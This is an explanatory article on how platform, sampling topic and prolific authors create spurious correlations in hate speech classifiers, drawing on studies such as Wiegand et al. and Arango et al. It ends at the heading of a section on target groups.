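# Platform, target group and writing style as spurious correlations in online hate speech classifiers

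## Hate speech classifiers and what makes a correlation spurious

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a protected group, such as a religion, an ethnic group or a gender. A hate speech classifier is a program that labels the text of a post as hateful or not hateful, or scores how likely the hateful label is. Social media companies use classifiers to remove posts or choose which posts human moderators look at, and social scientists use them to measure how much hate speech circulates online.

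Most hate speech classifiers learn from posts that people have labelled by hand. In those collections, the hateful posts often differ from the rest in other ways too. They may come mostly from one platform, mostly attack one group, or share a writing style. A classifier that relies on these differences instead of the hatred can do well on new posts from the same collection but badly on posts from elsewhere.

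Many classifier errors come from confusing hate speech with similar kinds of language. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, treat offensive language as the broader category, which includes rudeness and profanity not aimed at any group. A personal attack targets an individual for any reason, while hate speech targets people because of their actual or perceived identity.

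### How a classifier comes by its judgements

Hate speech classifiers are usually built by fine-tuning, which takes a language model that has already learned general patterns of wording from a large body of text and continues its training on labelled posts. The model estimates the probability that each post is hateful, and the training program compares this with the annotators' label and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) describe a typical set-up in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*. They fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model with about 110 million parameters, on 80% of each dataset, keeping 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test. Each run made four passes through the data and took between 10 and 40 minutes. Because hateful posts were the minority, they gave errors on those posts extra weight.

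In that procedure, the model gets its definition of hate only from the labels, and it can use any feature of the text that lowers the error, whether or not that feature relates to hate. The choice of training posts therefore matters a great deal. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, found that nearly all systems for detecting online abuse depend on a training dataset, and reviewed 63 publicly available datasets.

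The alternative is to prompt a general model with a definition of hate speech and a post, and ask whether the post fits the definition. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when the prompt includes no labelled examples. The definition is explicit, but the model still has whatever associations it formed in its earlier training. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods across eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and found that classifiers trained for the task nearly always beat the prompted models. The prompted models were small, with 8 billion parameters each, so this is weak evidence about the best available models. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) later tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on random samples of tweets. It caught a large share of the hateful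 tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones, and the trained classifiers faced the same trade-off.

### Why training posts are not a random sample

Hateful posts are rare. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) puts abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets, depending on the kind of abuse. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) give a firmer figure for hate speech alone. They randomly sampled 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages from everything posted on 21 September 2022, and three native speakers labelled every tweet. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and in English 58 were (0.19%).

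At that rate, a team that wanted 1,000 hateful English tweets would have to label about 517,000 tweets. With three annotators per tweet, that would take about 1.5 million judgements, roughly as many as in that entire study, which was the largest manual annotation effort in the field. Few research groups can pay for this, so the people who build training datasets search for hateful posts, and their search methods affect what the datasets contain.

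However, two of the four datasets that Ramponi and Tonelli used were random samples, one from Gab, a social network with a free-speech policy, and one from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. About 7% of the Gab posts and 11% of the Stormfront posts were hateful. Random sampling is practical on platforms where hateful posts are common, but combining such a sample with one from a platform where they are rarer makes the hate label correlate with the platform.

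One of the two main strategies on mainstream platforms is boosted random sampling, which begins with a random sample and adds posts that are likely to be abusive. Founta and colleagues collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and removed spam, retweets and tweets in other languages. For the boosted sample, they kept tweets that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms and that an automatic sentiment tool rated as strongly negative. The final 80,000 tweets were 87.5% random and 12.5% boosted. Abusive and hateful tweets made up only about 4% of the random sample but a far larger share of the boosted one. Because every boosted tweet contains an offensive word, such words are more common among the hateful tweets in the finished dataset than among hateful tweets on Twitter at large.

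In topic sampling, also called biased topic sampling, researchers choose subjects, search terms or pages known to attract abuse and label the posts they find, without starting from a random sample. They therefore largely decide in advance what the posts will be about. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six widely used datasets, three boosted and three topic-sampled, and found that none was a pure random sample. They also measured how much of the abuse was explicit, meaning that it used abusive words, rather than implicit, relying on stereotype, irony or coded language. Between 65% and 77% of the abusive posts in the boosted datasets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words, compared with between 33% and 51% in the topic-sampled datasets.

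That comparison has the same kind of flaw that troubles classifiers, because its datasets differed in source (Wikipedia discussions, Twitter, Facebook) as well as in sampling strategy. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) therefore applied both strategies to the same source, once with Wikipedia comments and once with a larger collection from the Civil Comments platform. Topic samples were harder to classify in both. The F1 score on the abusive class, an accuracy measure explained below, fell from 65.6 to 52.0 on Wikipedia and from 33.7 to 28.9 on Civil Comments. But the gap between the two sources was larger than either fall, and Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling strategy. Their test probably understates the effect of topic sampling, since their topic samples were drawn from existing collections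 rather than from a free search.

Keyword searches also miss hateful posts that contain none of the keywords, so a classifier trained only on their results has no examples of such posts to learn from. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) measures this gap by counting the hateful posts that contain no known hate word, as a percentage of those that do. The figure is zero by construction for a dataset built only from keyword matches. It was 10.4% for the dataset of Founta and colleagues, which has a large random part, and 14.6% for the paper's own dataset, which was built by selecting posts without a word list.

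*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline in which a sampling rule selects posts, annotators label them under a set of guidelines, and a model learns from the result. Untracked sampling rules can create spurious links between wording and label, and annotators can add more when they label the posts.

### How researchers score a classifier

Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful, and a classifier flags 120 posts. A confusion table compares the classifier's predictions with the annotators' labels.

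| | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Not hateful (900) | 60 | 840 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 60 of 120, or 50%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier caught, 60 of 100, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low; here it is 0.55. The same calculation for the non-hateful class gives 0.94. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the class scores, 0.74. The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the classifier flagged, 60 of 900, or 6.7%.

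Accuracy would be misleading because the classifier is right on 900 posts out of 1,000, and so is a program that never flags anything. Macro-F1 distinguishes the two, since the program that never flags anything scores zero on the hateful class and only 0.47 overall. Ramponi and Tonelli compute the false positive rate only on test posts that mention a minority group, which shows how often a classifier wrongly flags people for naming such a group.

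All these numbers depend on which posts are in the test set. An in-distribution test uses held-out posts from the same source as the training data, with the same platform, search terms, period and annotation instructions. An out-of-distribution test uses posts from another source. In-distribution testing is standard, and as Yin and Zubiaga point out, it assumes that future posts will resemble the collected ones. If an accident of the collection links a word to the hate label, the held-out posts contain the same link, so a classifier that relies on it still scores well.

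### Correlation, confounder, shortcut

A correlation, in the broad sense, is any observed relationship between two variables. It is causal if changing one variable would change the other. In statistics, a non-causal correlation is called spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the brightness. The moon's phase is a confounder, an outside factor that influences both variables. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations across machine learning, also includes correlations that arise by coincidence, without a confounder.

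For posts, the equivalent of changing the tide is editing the text. Removing "RT", the abbreviation that marks a retweet, from a hateful post leaves it as hateful as before, so if "RT" predicts the hate label in a dataset, the correlation is spurious. Replacing a slur with a polite word may well change the label. Identity terms, which name a group without insulting it, fall between these two cases. If "accountants" replaces "Muslims" in a sentence that calls for the expulsion of all Muslims, the sentence is no longer hate speech by the usual definitions, because accountants are not a protected group. The identity term therefore matters to the label, but only in combination with the attack, so inferring hate speech from the term alone is spurious.

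A shortcut is a spurious correlation in the data that a trained classifier uses. When two classifiers are trained on the same flawed dataset, only one may come to depend on the flaw, perhaps because the other started from a better language model, which made the content of the posts easier to use. Counting words in the dataset reveals the correlation, but establishing that it is a shortcut requires examining the classifier.

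### An example with two platforms

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 posts from platform A, of which 600 are hateful, and 1,000 from platform B, of which 100 are hateful. A marker with no hateful meaning, such as a formatting habit or a bit of local slang, appears in 80% of A's posts and 10% of B's. On each platform, it is equally common in hateful and non-hateful posts.

| | With marker: hateful / all | Share hateful | Without marker: hateful / all | Share hateful |
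|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 480 / 800 | 60% | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Platform B | 10 / 100 | 10% | 90 / 900 | 10% |
| Pooled | 490 / 900 | 54% | 210 / 1,100 | 19% |

On platform A, 60% of posts are hateful, whether or not they have the marker. On platform B, 10% are, again regardless of the marker. Yet in the pooled data, 54% of posts with the marker are hateful, against 19% of those without it. This difference arises without any labelling errors, because the marker is associated with platform A, where most of the hateful posts came from.

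The size of the effect follows a short formula. Let w be the share of posts from platform A, m the frequency of the marker on each platform, and h the share of hateful posts on each. If marker and label are unrelated within each platform, their covariance in the pooled data, a measure of how far they vary together, is

w(1 − w) × (m_A − m_B) × (h_A − h_B).

Here that is 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.0875. The product is zero if any factor is zero. A marker that is equally common on both platforms therefore creates no spurious correlation, even if one platform is much more hateful. The same is true of a marker found on only one platform, if both platforms contribute the same proportion of hateful posts. Real platforms commonly differ both in how often a marker appears and in the proportion of posts that are hateful.

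A crude classifier could flag every post with the marker and ignore the rest of the text. On a held-out test set with the same mixture, it reaches a macro-F1 of 0.68, against 0.39 for a program that flags nothing. If it is then applied to a third platform, where 10% of posts are hateful and 80% of all posts contain the marker, again regardless of label, it flags 800 of every 1,000 posts, and 720 of those are harmless. Its precision there is 10%, the same as random flagging would achieve, and its false positive rate is 80%.

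The marker was good evidence on the pooled data, and anyone guessing the labels of posts from that same mixture without reading them should have used it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* describes a spurious attribute as non-predictive of the label, which can only mean non-predictive once the confounder is held fixed. The correlation is spurious relative to a purpose, in this case recognising hate wherever it appears. A moderation team that will only ever see posts from A and B in equal numbers might reasonably accept it, but would still flag A's harmless users at a far higher rate than B's.

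Target group and writing style can be spuriously correlated with the hate speech label, just as platform can. If a dataset's hateful posts are mostly about one group and its harmless posts are mostly about other things, the group's name becomes a marker of hate. The arithmetic is the same as for platform, but deciding what to hold fixed is harder because the target, unlike the platform, is part of what the post says. Causal graphs can help with that decision.

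### What a spurious correlation is not

Classifiers also fail on new data for reasons that have nothing to do with shortcuts, and the remedies differ.

Annotation error means that a post has the wrong label. In the example above, every label was right, so relabelling would not have helped. Random errors weaken all correlations, including genuine ones. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can create a correlation. If annotators misread a dialect as abusive, the classifier learns to associate that dialect with abuse. Razo and Kübler recount this pattern from earlier work on African-American English.

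It is often hard to say what counts as an error. In *HateDay*, which uses tweets from a single day in 2022, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but high agreement is easy to reach when most tweets are obviously harmless. Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the 2026 study, kappa for the three-way choice between hateful, offensive and neutral was moderate at best, at 0.50 over all samples and 0.42 for English.

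A change in prevalence, or how common hate is, can sharply lower precision even when a classifier uses no shortcut. The classifier in the confusion table has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 6.7%. If both stayed the same on English Twitter, where 0.19% of tweets are hateful, then among 100,000 tweets it would catch 114 of the 190 hateful ones and flag about 6,650 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 50% to under 2%. The classifier would still be as good at telling hateful from harmless posts, but harmless posts would outnumber hateful ones by more than 500 to 1.

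In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues scored models by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The average was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on a representative sample of tweets. Academic test sets therefore greatly overstate how well the models work in real use, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from shortcuts. A random ranking of posts has an average precision equal to the prevalence of hate, so the measure tends to fall when hate is rarer, even if the classifier distinguishes hateful posts from others just as well.

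Finally, the definition of hate can differ between datasets. *HateDay* counts attacks on political groups as hateful and reports an average prevalence of 0.7%. The 2026 study follows Twitter's policy, which does not protect political affiliation, and reports 0.29%. The effect is clearest in German. In *HateDay*, 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, and about two thirds of that hate was political. Without it, the rate would be about 0.34%, close to the 2026 study's 0.25%.

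Yin and Zubiaga found similar differences among the most used training sets. Under one set of guidelines, the use of a racist or sexist slur is grounds for the hateful label. Under another, an offensive word, however bad, does not by itself make a tweet hateful. A third covers only hatred of women and immigrants. If a classifier trained on the first dataset fails on the second, it may still have learned the first dataset's definition correctly, since the second dataset defines hate speech differently.

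A new platform usually brings a new prevalence, new annotators, new guidelines and new vocabulary, so a single drop in macro-F1 is not enough to identify which of these changes caused it. Arguing that a correlation is spurious requires evidence closer to the table of the two platforms, where the definition of hate speech stays the same and a feature's link with the label disappears when the suspected confounder is held fixed.

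### Sorting the words that predict the hate label

Some words that predict the hate label should predict it. Ramponi and Tonelli proposed sorting words by two criteria. The first is whether a word is authentic, meaning that it potentially conveys hatefulness or profanity or otherwise belongs to hateful contexts, or spurious, meaning that one would not expect it to predict hate. The second is whether it refers to a minority identity. Earlier work had separated three groups of words, and Ramponi and Tonelli added a fourth, spurious words unrelated to identity.

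| | Identity-related | Not identity-related |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | slurs and demeaning terms, such as "f*ggot" | swear words and words of violence or contempt, such as "kill" and "stupid" |
| Spurious | neutral names of groups, such as "muslim" and "women" | incidental words, such as "RT", "people" and "country" |

The table covers the 200 word pieces most strongly associated with the hate label across Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, as measured by a score based on how often the piece and the label occur together. Two annotators with a background in linguistics saw five example posts for each piece and decided whether it was potentially hateful and whether it related to a minority identity. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they discussed the disputed cases. Some of the remaining disputes concerned ambiguous word fragments, while in others the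 annotators disagreed about what a term means.

Spurious incidental words mostly lower accuracy on new data, since the coincidence that linked them to hate is unlikely to recur elsewhere, whereas spurious identity terms harm particular people. They lead the classifier to flag members of a group who mention their own identity, and other people who ask a question about the group.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves, often with affection, are hard to sort as authentic or spurious. Ramponi and Tonelli place them with the authentic identity-related words, which is defensible on their definition because the slurs can convey hatred and frequently appear in hateful posts. Under the edit test, however, the right label can change if the same post comes from a member of the group instead of an outsider. Whether the post is hateful then depends on who is speaking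 to whom, which the text may not reveal. In a community where friendly use dominates, the slur may not predict hate at all. It then works like a spurious word, because a classifier that learned the link elsewhere will flag that community's ordinary conversation.

Less dramatic cases raise the same doubt. The authentic list includes "racist", a word that people naturally use when they complain about racism. The spurious list includes "illegal", which is harmless in a post about parking but much less so before "immigrants". Swear words also count as authentic, yet they account for a large share of false positives. Tonneau and colleagues examined the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores in each language and found that, on average, 38% were offensive but did not attack any protected group.

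The fourfold table is best taken as a list of possible spurious correlations. Whether a word's link with hate is spurious depends on the sentence around it and the community that uses it, and classifying each word only once cannot account for either. Ramponi and Tonelli's experiments removed or masked only the words they had classed as spurious, so reclaimed slurs and plain profanity stayed in the training data with their links to the hate label intact.

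## Platform and data source as a shortcut

A hate speech classifier usually receives only the text of a post, not the name of the site it came from. But people on different sites write about different subjects in different ways, so the text often reveals the site, and a classifier can use these differences as a shortcut.

### How a platform becomes tied to the label

Platforms differ in what they delete. *HatePRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules of 14 platforms and found that Gab, Telegram, WhatsApp and TikTok had no strict definition of hate speech. Gab, Telegram and WhatsApp also didn't use automatic moderation, though almost all the others did. Researchers can only collect posts that moderators have left up, so datasets from two platforms can contain different shares of hateful posts even if users post hate at the same rate on both.

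Posts continue to be deleted after a dataset is published. The popular Waseem dataset, discussed below, consists of tweet identifiers, so each research team has to download the texts again. Wiegand and colleagues' copy had 16,165 tweets, of which 35.3% were abusive. In late 2018, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, could recover only 14,949, of which 32.4% were hateful. If the later copy is a subset of the earlier one, about 70% of the missing tweets were hateful.

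The users differ too. Gab has set itself up as a rival to mainstream sites and a home for far-right speech. Reddit consists of separate forums, so a Reddit dataset depends heavily on which forums its makers chose. Some Reddit forums are sexist and anti-feminist communities, as Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) note in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*.

The topics discussed on a platform depend on its users. Ramponi and Tonelli ranked the word pieces that best predicted the hate label on each platform. Those from the white supremacist forum Stormfront were mostly about race, those from Gab leaned towards religion, and those from Reddit and Twitter were more mixed. Hateful posts also target different groups on different platforms.

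Formatting marks are the clearest case. "RT" came third in the Twitter ranking, and "[user]", a placeholder that replaces user names in anonymised tweets, came fifth. A BERT classifier wrongly flagged a retweet whose only other content was "I'm mad at this". When Ramponi and Tonelli averaged the scores over all four platforms, "RT" dropped out of the top ten. How a classifier treats "RT" depends on the mixture of training data. In that Twitter dataset it counted as evidence of hate, but if researchers pooled tweets with posts from a much more hateful site, "RT" would mark a post as a tweet and so count as evidence against hate.

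The strength of these links depends on the share of hateful posts collected from each site. *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) lists a widely used pair of datasets in which 75.5% of the Gab posts but only 26.5% of the tweets are hateful. Both datasets come from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 20,148 posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The Gab figure counts offensive posts as hateful, but counting the tweets the same way gives 33.5%, not 26.5%. Counting only posts labelled hateful gives 47.1% for Gab and 7.8% for Twitter.

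Under any of these counts, platform is a strong predictor. A program that flagged every Gab post and no tweets, without using the text, would have a macro-F1 of 73 out of 100 on the collection. This figure counts offensive posts as hateful and excludes the 919 posts on which all three annotators disagreed. A text classifier has to guess the platform from the wording, so it would gain somewhat less from platform alone.

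However, the 75.5% applies only to the dataset, for which Mathew and colleagues selected posts with a list of abusive and hateful terms. In the random sample of Gab posts that Ramponi and Tonelli used, only about 7% were hateful. *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2024) lists four English Twitter datasets whose hateful share also varies, from 5.8% to 42.1%, partly because their makers defined hate differently. A classifier that seems to have learned to associate Gab with hate may instead have learned the search terms used to collect the posts.

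### Topic bias

The best-documented case of a data source acting as a shortcut is a set of about 16,000 tweets, labelled racist, sexist or neither, that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. By 2019 it was by far the most used dataset for detecting abusive language, and Wiegand and colleagues noticed that classifiers did suspiciously well on it. Abuse without abusive words should be harder to detect, and in the five other datasets they examined, the macro-F1 of a simple classifier, FastText, fell from 88.2 to 70.4 as the share of explicit abuse fell. The Waseem dataset's share, 44.4%, was between those of two datasets on which FastText scored 71.8 and 70.4, yet it scored 80.5 on the Waseem dataset.

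To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the dataset by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

A word's PMI with a label is zero if the two are independent, and highest if the word occurs only with that label. In the Waseem dataset, a word found only in abusive tweets has a PMI of log(1/0.353), or 1.5 in base 2, whether it occurs ten times or a thousand. A high PMI therefore doesn't show that a word is common enough to matter.

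The ten words with the highest PMI for abuse were "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". Many of the tweets discussed whether women were fit to be football commentators, and Wiegand and colleagues found that the sports words were very frequent and appeared almost only in abusive tweets. They compared this list with one from the dataset of Founta and colleagues, which began with a random sample. All ten words on that list were swear words, slurs or insults. Both datasets come from Twitter, so the platform cannot explain the difference.

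Other topic-sampled datasets had the same problem. In one, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors of abuse, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In a set of Facebook posts, common Arabic personal names predicted abuse.

To see whether a classifier relied on these words, Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText on the Waseem dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive. So at least 325 of the classifier's 350 flags were wrong, and it flagged at least 68% of the non-abusive tweets.

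They also measured how much the score on the dataset's own test set depended on such words. From the 100 words with the highest PMI, they picked 25 topic words that they thought had nothing to do with abuse, deleted them from all the tweets, and retrained and retested the classifier. Macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they instead deleted the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used to find tweets, it fell to 76.3. One of those terms, "WomenAgainstFeminism", was associated with abusive tweets, while another, "gamergate", was associated with harmless ones.

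The 25 words made up about 0.2% of the vocabulary, so a fall of nearly six points is large. It probably understates the bias, because Wiegand and colleagues examined only the top 100 words. The retrained classifier could still rely on other words associated with the same subjects, or on the habits of the people who wrote the tweets.

### Author bias

A single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the Waseem dataset, 1,915 in all, while the next most prolific account wrote eight. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can exploit this without user names by learning an author's favourite phrases and subjects from the text. Two teams gave their classifiers author information and reported good results, but Wiegand and colleagues point out that they tested only on this dataset.

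Arango and colleagues ran into the same problem while trying to reproduce two systems with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on the Waseem dataset. They first found errors in how the systems were tested. One system had learned its word features from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. The other had duplicated hateful tweets several times before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. Correcting these errors lowered macro-F1 from 93.1 to 73.1 and from 94.5 to 79.6.

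The corrected scores still depended on who wrote the tweets. In the copy of the dataset that Arango and colleagues recovered, two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and the other wrote 96% of the racist ones. Arango and colleagues imagined a program that recognises only these two users, labels all tweets by the first as sexist and all tweets by the second as racist, and labels everything else harmless. They put its F1 at 87%, while averaging the F1 scores of the three classes, using their rounded figures, gives about 84%. Either score would beat both corrected systems, even though the program does not detect racism or sexism itself.

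One study tested how far two existing classifiers relied on who wrote the tweets by dividing the data so that no user had tweets in both the training and the test set. Macro-F1 dropped to 43.9 for one classifier and 34.9 for the other, which caught only 3.5% of the hateful tweets. Judging from the reported precision and recall, a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 32.

Only part of that drop comes from the systems no longer being able to recognise authors. The new test had two classes instead of three, and slightly more than half of its tweets were hateful, compared with a third in the full dataset. Each training set also had to contain at least 85% of each class, so the main author of racist tweets was always in it. The systems had to learn to detect racism almost entirely from one person's tweets, and that person may have written about different subjects from other users.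 Separating users therefore removes some topic bias from the test as well as author bias.

To make the training set less lopsided, Arango and colleagues then allowed each user at most 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another Twitter dataset under the same limit. The new set had 7,006 tweets, about half the original number. On a third Twitter dataset, from the SemEval 2019 competition, F1 on the hateful class rose from about 21 to 52.8 for one system and 62.3 for the other.

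That gain came with a sharp rise in the false positive rate, from 4% to 58% for one system and from 6.5% to 67.5% for the other, while macro-F1 improved only from about 47 to 51.6 and 54.1. The hateful share of the training data also increased, from 32% to 42%, and the added tweets brought in another team's topics and labelling rules. The experiment supports limiting how much prolific users contribute to the training data, but the effect of that limit can't be separated from those of the other changes.

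Most published datasets don't allow such checks because they omit user identifiers. When Arango and colleagues asked the SemEval organisers which tweets shared an author, the organisers declined to say, citing privacy and arguing that hate speech detection should focus on language, not users.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Biases peculiar to one dataset should stop helping a classifier when it is tested on another. Wiegand and colleagues merged the labels in their six datasets, all sampled by others, into abusive and not abusive. They then trained FastText on each dataset in turn and tested it on the other five. The table gives macro-F1, with the score on held-out posts from the same dataset in bold.

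| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi (various) | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner (various) | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
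| Kumar (Facebook) | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

Classifiers transferred reasonably well among the boosted random samples (Kaggle, Founta and Razavi) but much worse among the topic-sampled datasets (Warner, Waseem and Kumar). Wiegand and colleagues concluded that data bias had caused the high score on the Waseem dataset.

The table also shows that a classifier trained on data from another platform can do better than one trained on a different dataset from the same platform. On the Founta tweets, a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored only 1.5 points below one trained on Founta tweets. A classifier trained on the Waseem tweets scored 26.4 points below the Founta-trained one, although both datasets come from Twitter.

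Sampling alone may not have caused the larger loss, because the Waseem and Founta datasets also differ in their authors, labelling instructions and dates. Merging the labels into two classes gives both datasets the same label names, but annotators still made their decisions under different instructions.

### Why platform is hard to separate from dataset

Most comparisons between platforms use one dataset for each, so any difference in score combines the effects of platform, sampling, annotation rules and collection period. Adding more datasets helps little if they also differ in all four.

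Hate speech datasets usually differ in more than their platform. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) pools sixteen public datasets with different guidelines, topics and label categories, and urges caution in comparing them. *PersonaHate* (2026) still describes poor transfer between datasets as a common failure, and its own test sets differ in source, labelling scheme and definition. The date of the posts also matters, even on a single site. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) cites earlier work by Florio and colleagues in which classifiers were brittle when tested on posts from a different period.

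The choice of platforms makes this worse. In the 38 dataset papers that Rizwan and colleagues examined, X (formerly Twitter) accounted for more than half of the data sources, while YouTube, Instagram, Reddit and WhatsApp each appeared in fewer than 10% of the papers. Many platforms have too few datasets to distinguish characteristics of the platform from effects of how a team sampled it.

Razo and Kübler's experiment on Wikipedia and Civil Comments removes part of the problem, because only the sampling changes within each source. From each source they drew three boosted random samples and three topic samples of 20,000 posts. The topic samples contained words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". Their classifier was a support vector machine, an older method, which they trained on sequences of one to three words.

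Like the F1 scores given earlier, the shares of abusive posts support their conclusion that the source can matter more than the sampling strategy. Topic sampling reduced the share on Wikipedia from 9.5% to 6.2% but raised it on Civil Comments from 8.1% to 9.3%. Both resulting shares are far below the 35.3% and 58.1% of the Waseem and Kumar datasets, which suggests that topic sampling alone does not produce such high shares.

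They also counted the abusive posts that contained a word from a lexicon they had checked by hand. On Wikipedia the share was 64% in the boosted samples and 65% in the topic samples, and on Civil Comments it was 32% and 39%. Topic sampling produced a slightly higher share of explicit abuse, the opposite of the pattern across Wiegand and colleagues' six datasets. The difference between sources was again much larger than the difference between sampling methods.

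Razo and Kübler overstate the contrast. They say that sampling made a difference of only about 1% in their data, compared with up to 18 points between the six datasets. But the 18 points are in macro-F1, while the 1% roughly matches the change in accuracy on Civil Comments. Averaging their class scores shows that macro-F1 fell by 6.6 points on Wikipedia and 2.7 on Civil Comments. The gap between the two sources is still larger, at 16.4 points, so their conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin.

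The effect of topic sampling also depends on which topics are chosen. Selecting only Civil Comments posts that mentioned "Trump" gave an F1 of 38.9 on abusive posts, ten points higher than with the broad list of topics and higher even than in the boosted samples.

The sources in this experiment differ in more than platform. A Wikipedia post counted as abusive if it was labelled toxic or severely toxic, while a Civil Comments post needed a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The Wikipedia dataset also includes extra posts by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, while it is unclear how the Civil Comments posts were selected. Razo and Kübler isolated the effect of sampling within each source, but the gap between the sources may still reflect the platform, the labelling rule or how the posts were originally collected.

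Unlike the table of six datasets, Razo and Kübler's experiment measures how hard the posts are to classify, because they trained and tested on the same kind of sample. That difficulty doesn't show whether a source contains shortcuts, since a hard source may have none and an easy one, like the Waseem dataset, can be full of them. Only a test on data from another source can show whether what the classifier learned still works there.

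### Platforms compared under one annotation scheme

Mathew and colleagues had the same annotators label posts from Twitter and Gab under the same instructions, so different guidelines cannot explain why the share of hateful posts differs between the two sites. The difference may still partly reflect how and when the posts were collected, since they took tweets from January 2019 to June 2020 but reused Gab posts from an earlier dataset.

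Kirk and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison of platforms with a dataset of sexist posts. They took 10,000 posts each from Gab and Reddit, all written between August 2016 and October 2018, and applied the same six sampling methods to both. Three of 19 trained annotators, all women, labelled each post, and experts settled disagreements. However, they sampled the Gab posts from a random million across the whole site, and the Reddit posts from 24 forums for groups such as incels and men's rights activists. If a classifier behaved differently on the two halves, it could be reacting to the platform or to the selection of forums likely to contain sexism.

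In the most recent comparison, *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026) labelled 500 comments from each of four Chinese platforms: Weibo, Xiaohongshu, Tieba and Zhihu. They used one scheme throughout and labelled for offensiveness, which is broader than hate speech. They then tested a classifier trained on COLD, an older dataset with posts from Weibo and Zhihu. It caught 49% of the offensive comments from Tieba, which is not in COLD, but only 34% of those from Weibo. If the platform were decisive, the classifier should have done better on Weibo than on Tieba.

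Ren and colleagues also measured how much each set of comments differed from COLD, using a distance that is larger when a program can more easily tell two collections apart. Weibo's distance was 1.67, almost the same as Xiaohongshu's (1.69), although Xiaohongshu is absent from COLD. Tieba's was 1.32 and Zhihu's 0.96. Ren and colleagues suggest that the Weibo comments differed from those in COLD because they were collected at a different time, covered different topics and were preprocessed differently.

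The labels were more reliable for some platforms than for others, even though all the comments were annotated under the same scheme. Annotators agreed on 92.5% of the Zhihu comments but only 62.5% of the Tieba comments. The collection methods also differed. The team gathered the Weibo and Xiaohongshu comments itself from trending topics, and took the Tieba and Zhihu comments from an existing dataset, ToxiCN.

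The distances between the four platforms follow that division. Weibo and Xiaohongshu were the closest pair, at 0.45, followed by Tieba and Zhihu, at 0.85. Every pair that combined the two collections was further apart, with distances from 0.91 to 1.33. Weibo and Xiaohongshu may have similar users, but the same pattern would appear if the distance mainly reflected who collected the comments and how.

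## Target groups and identity terms as a shortcut

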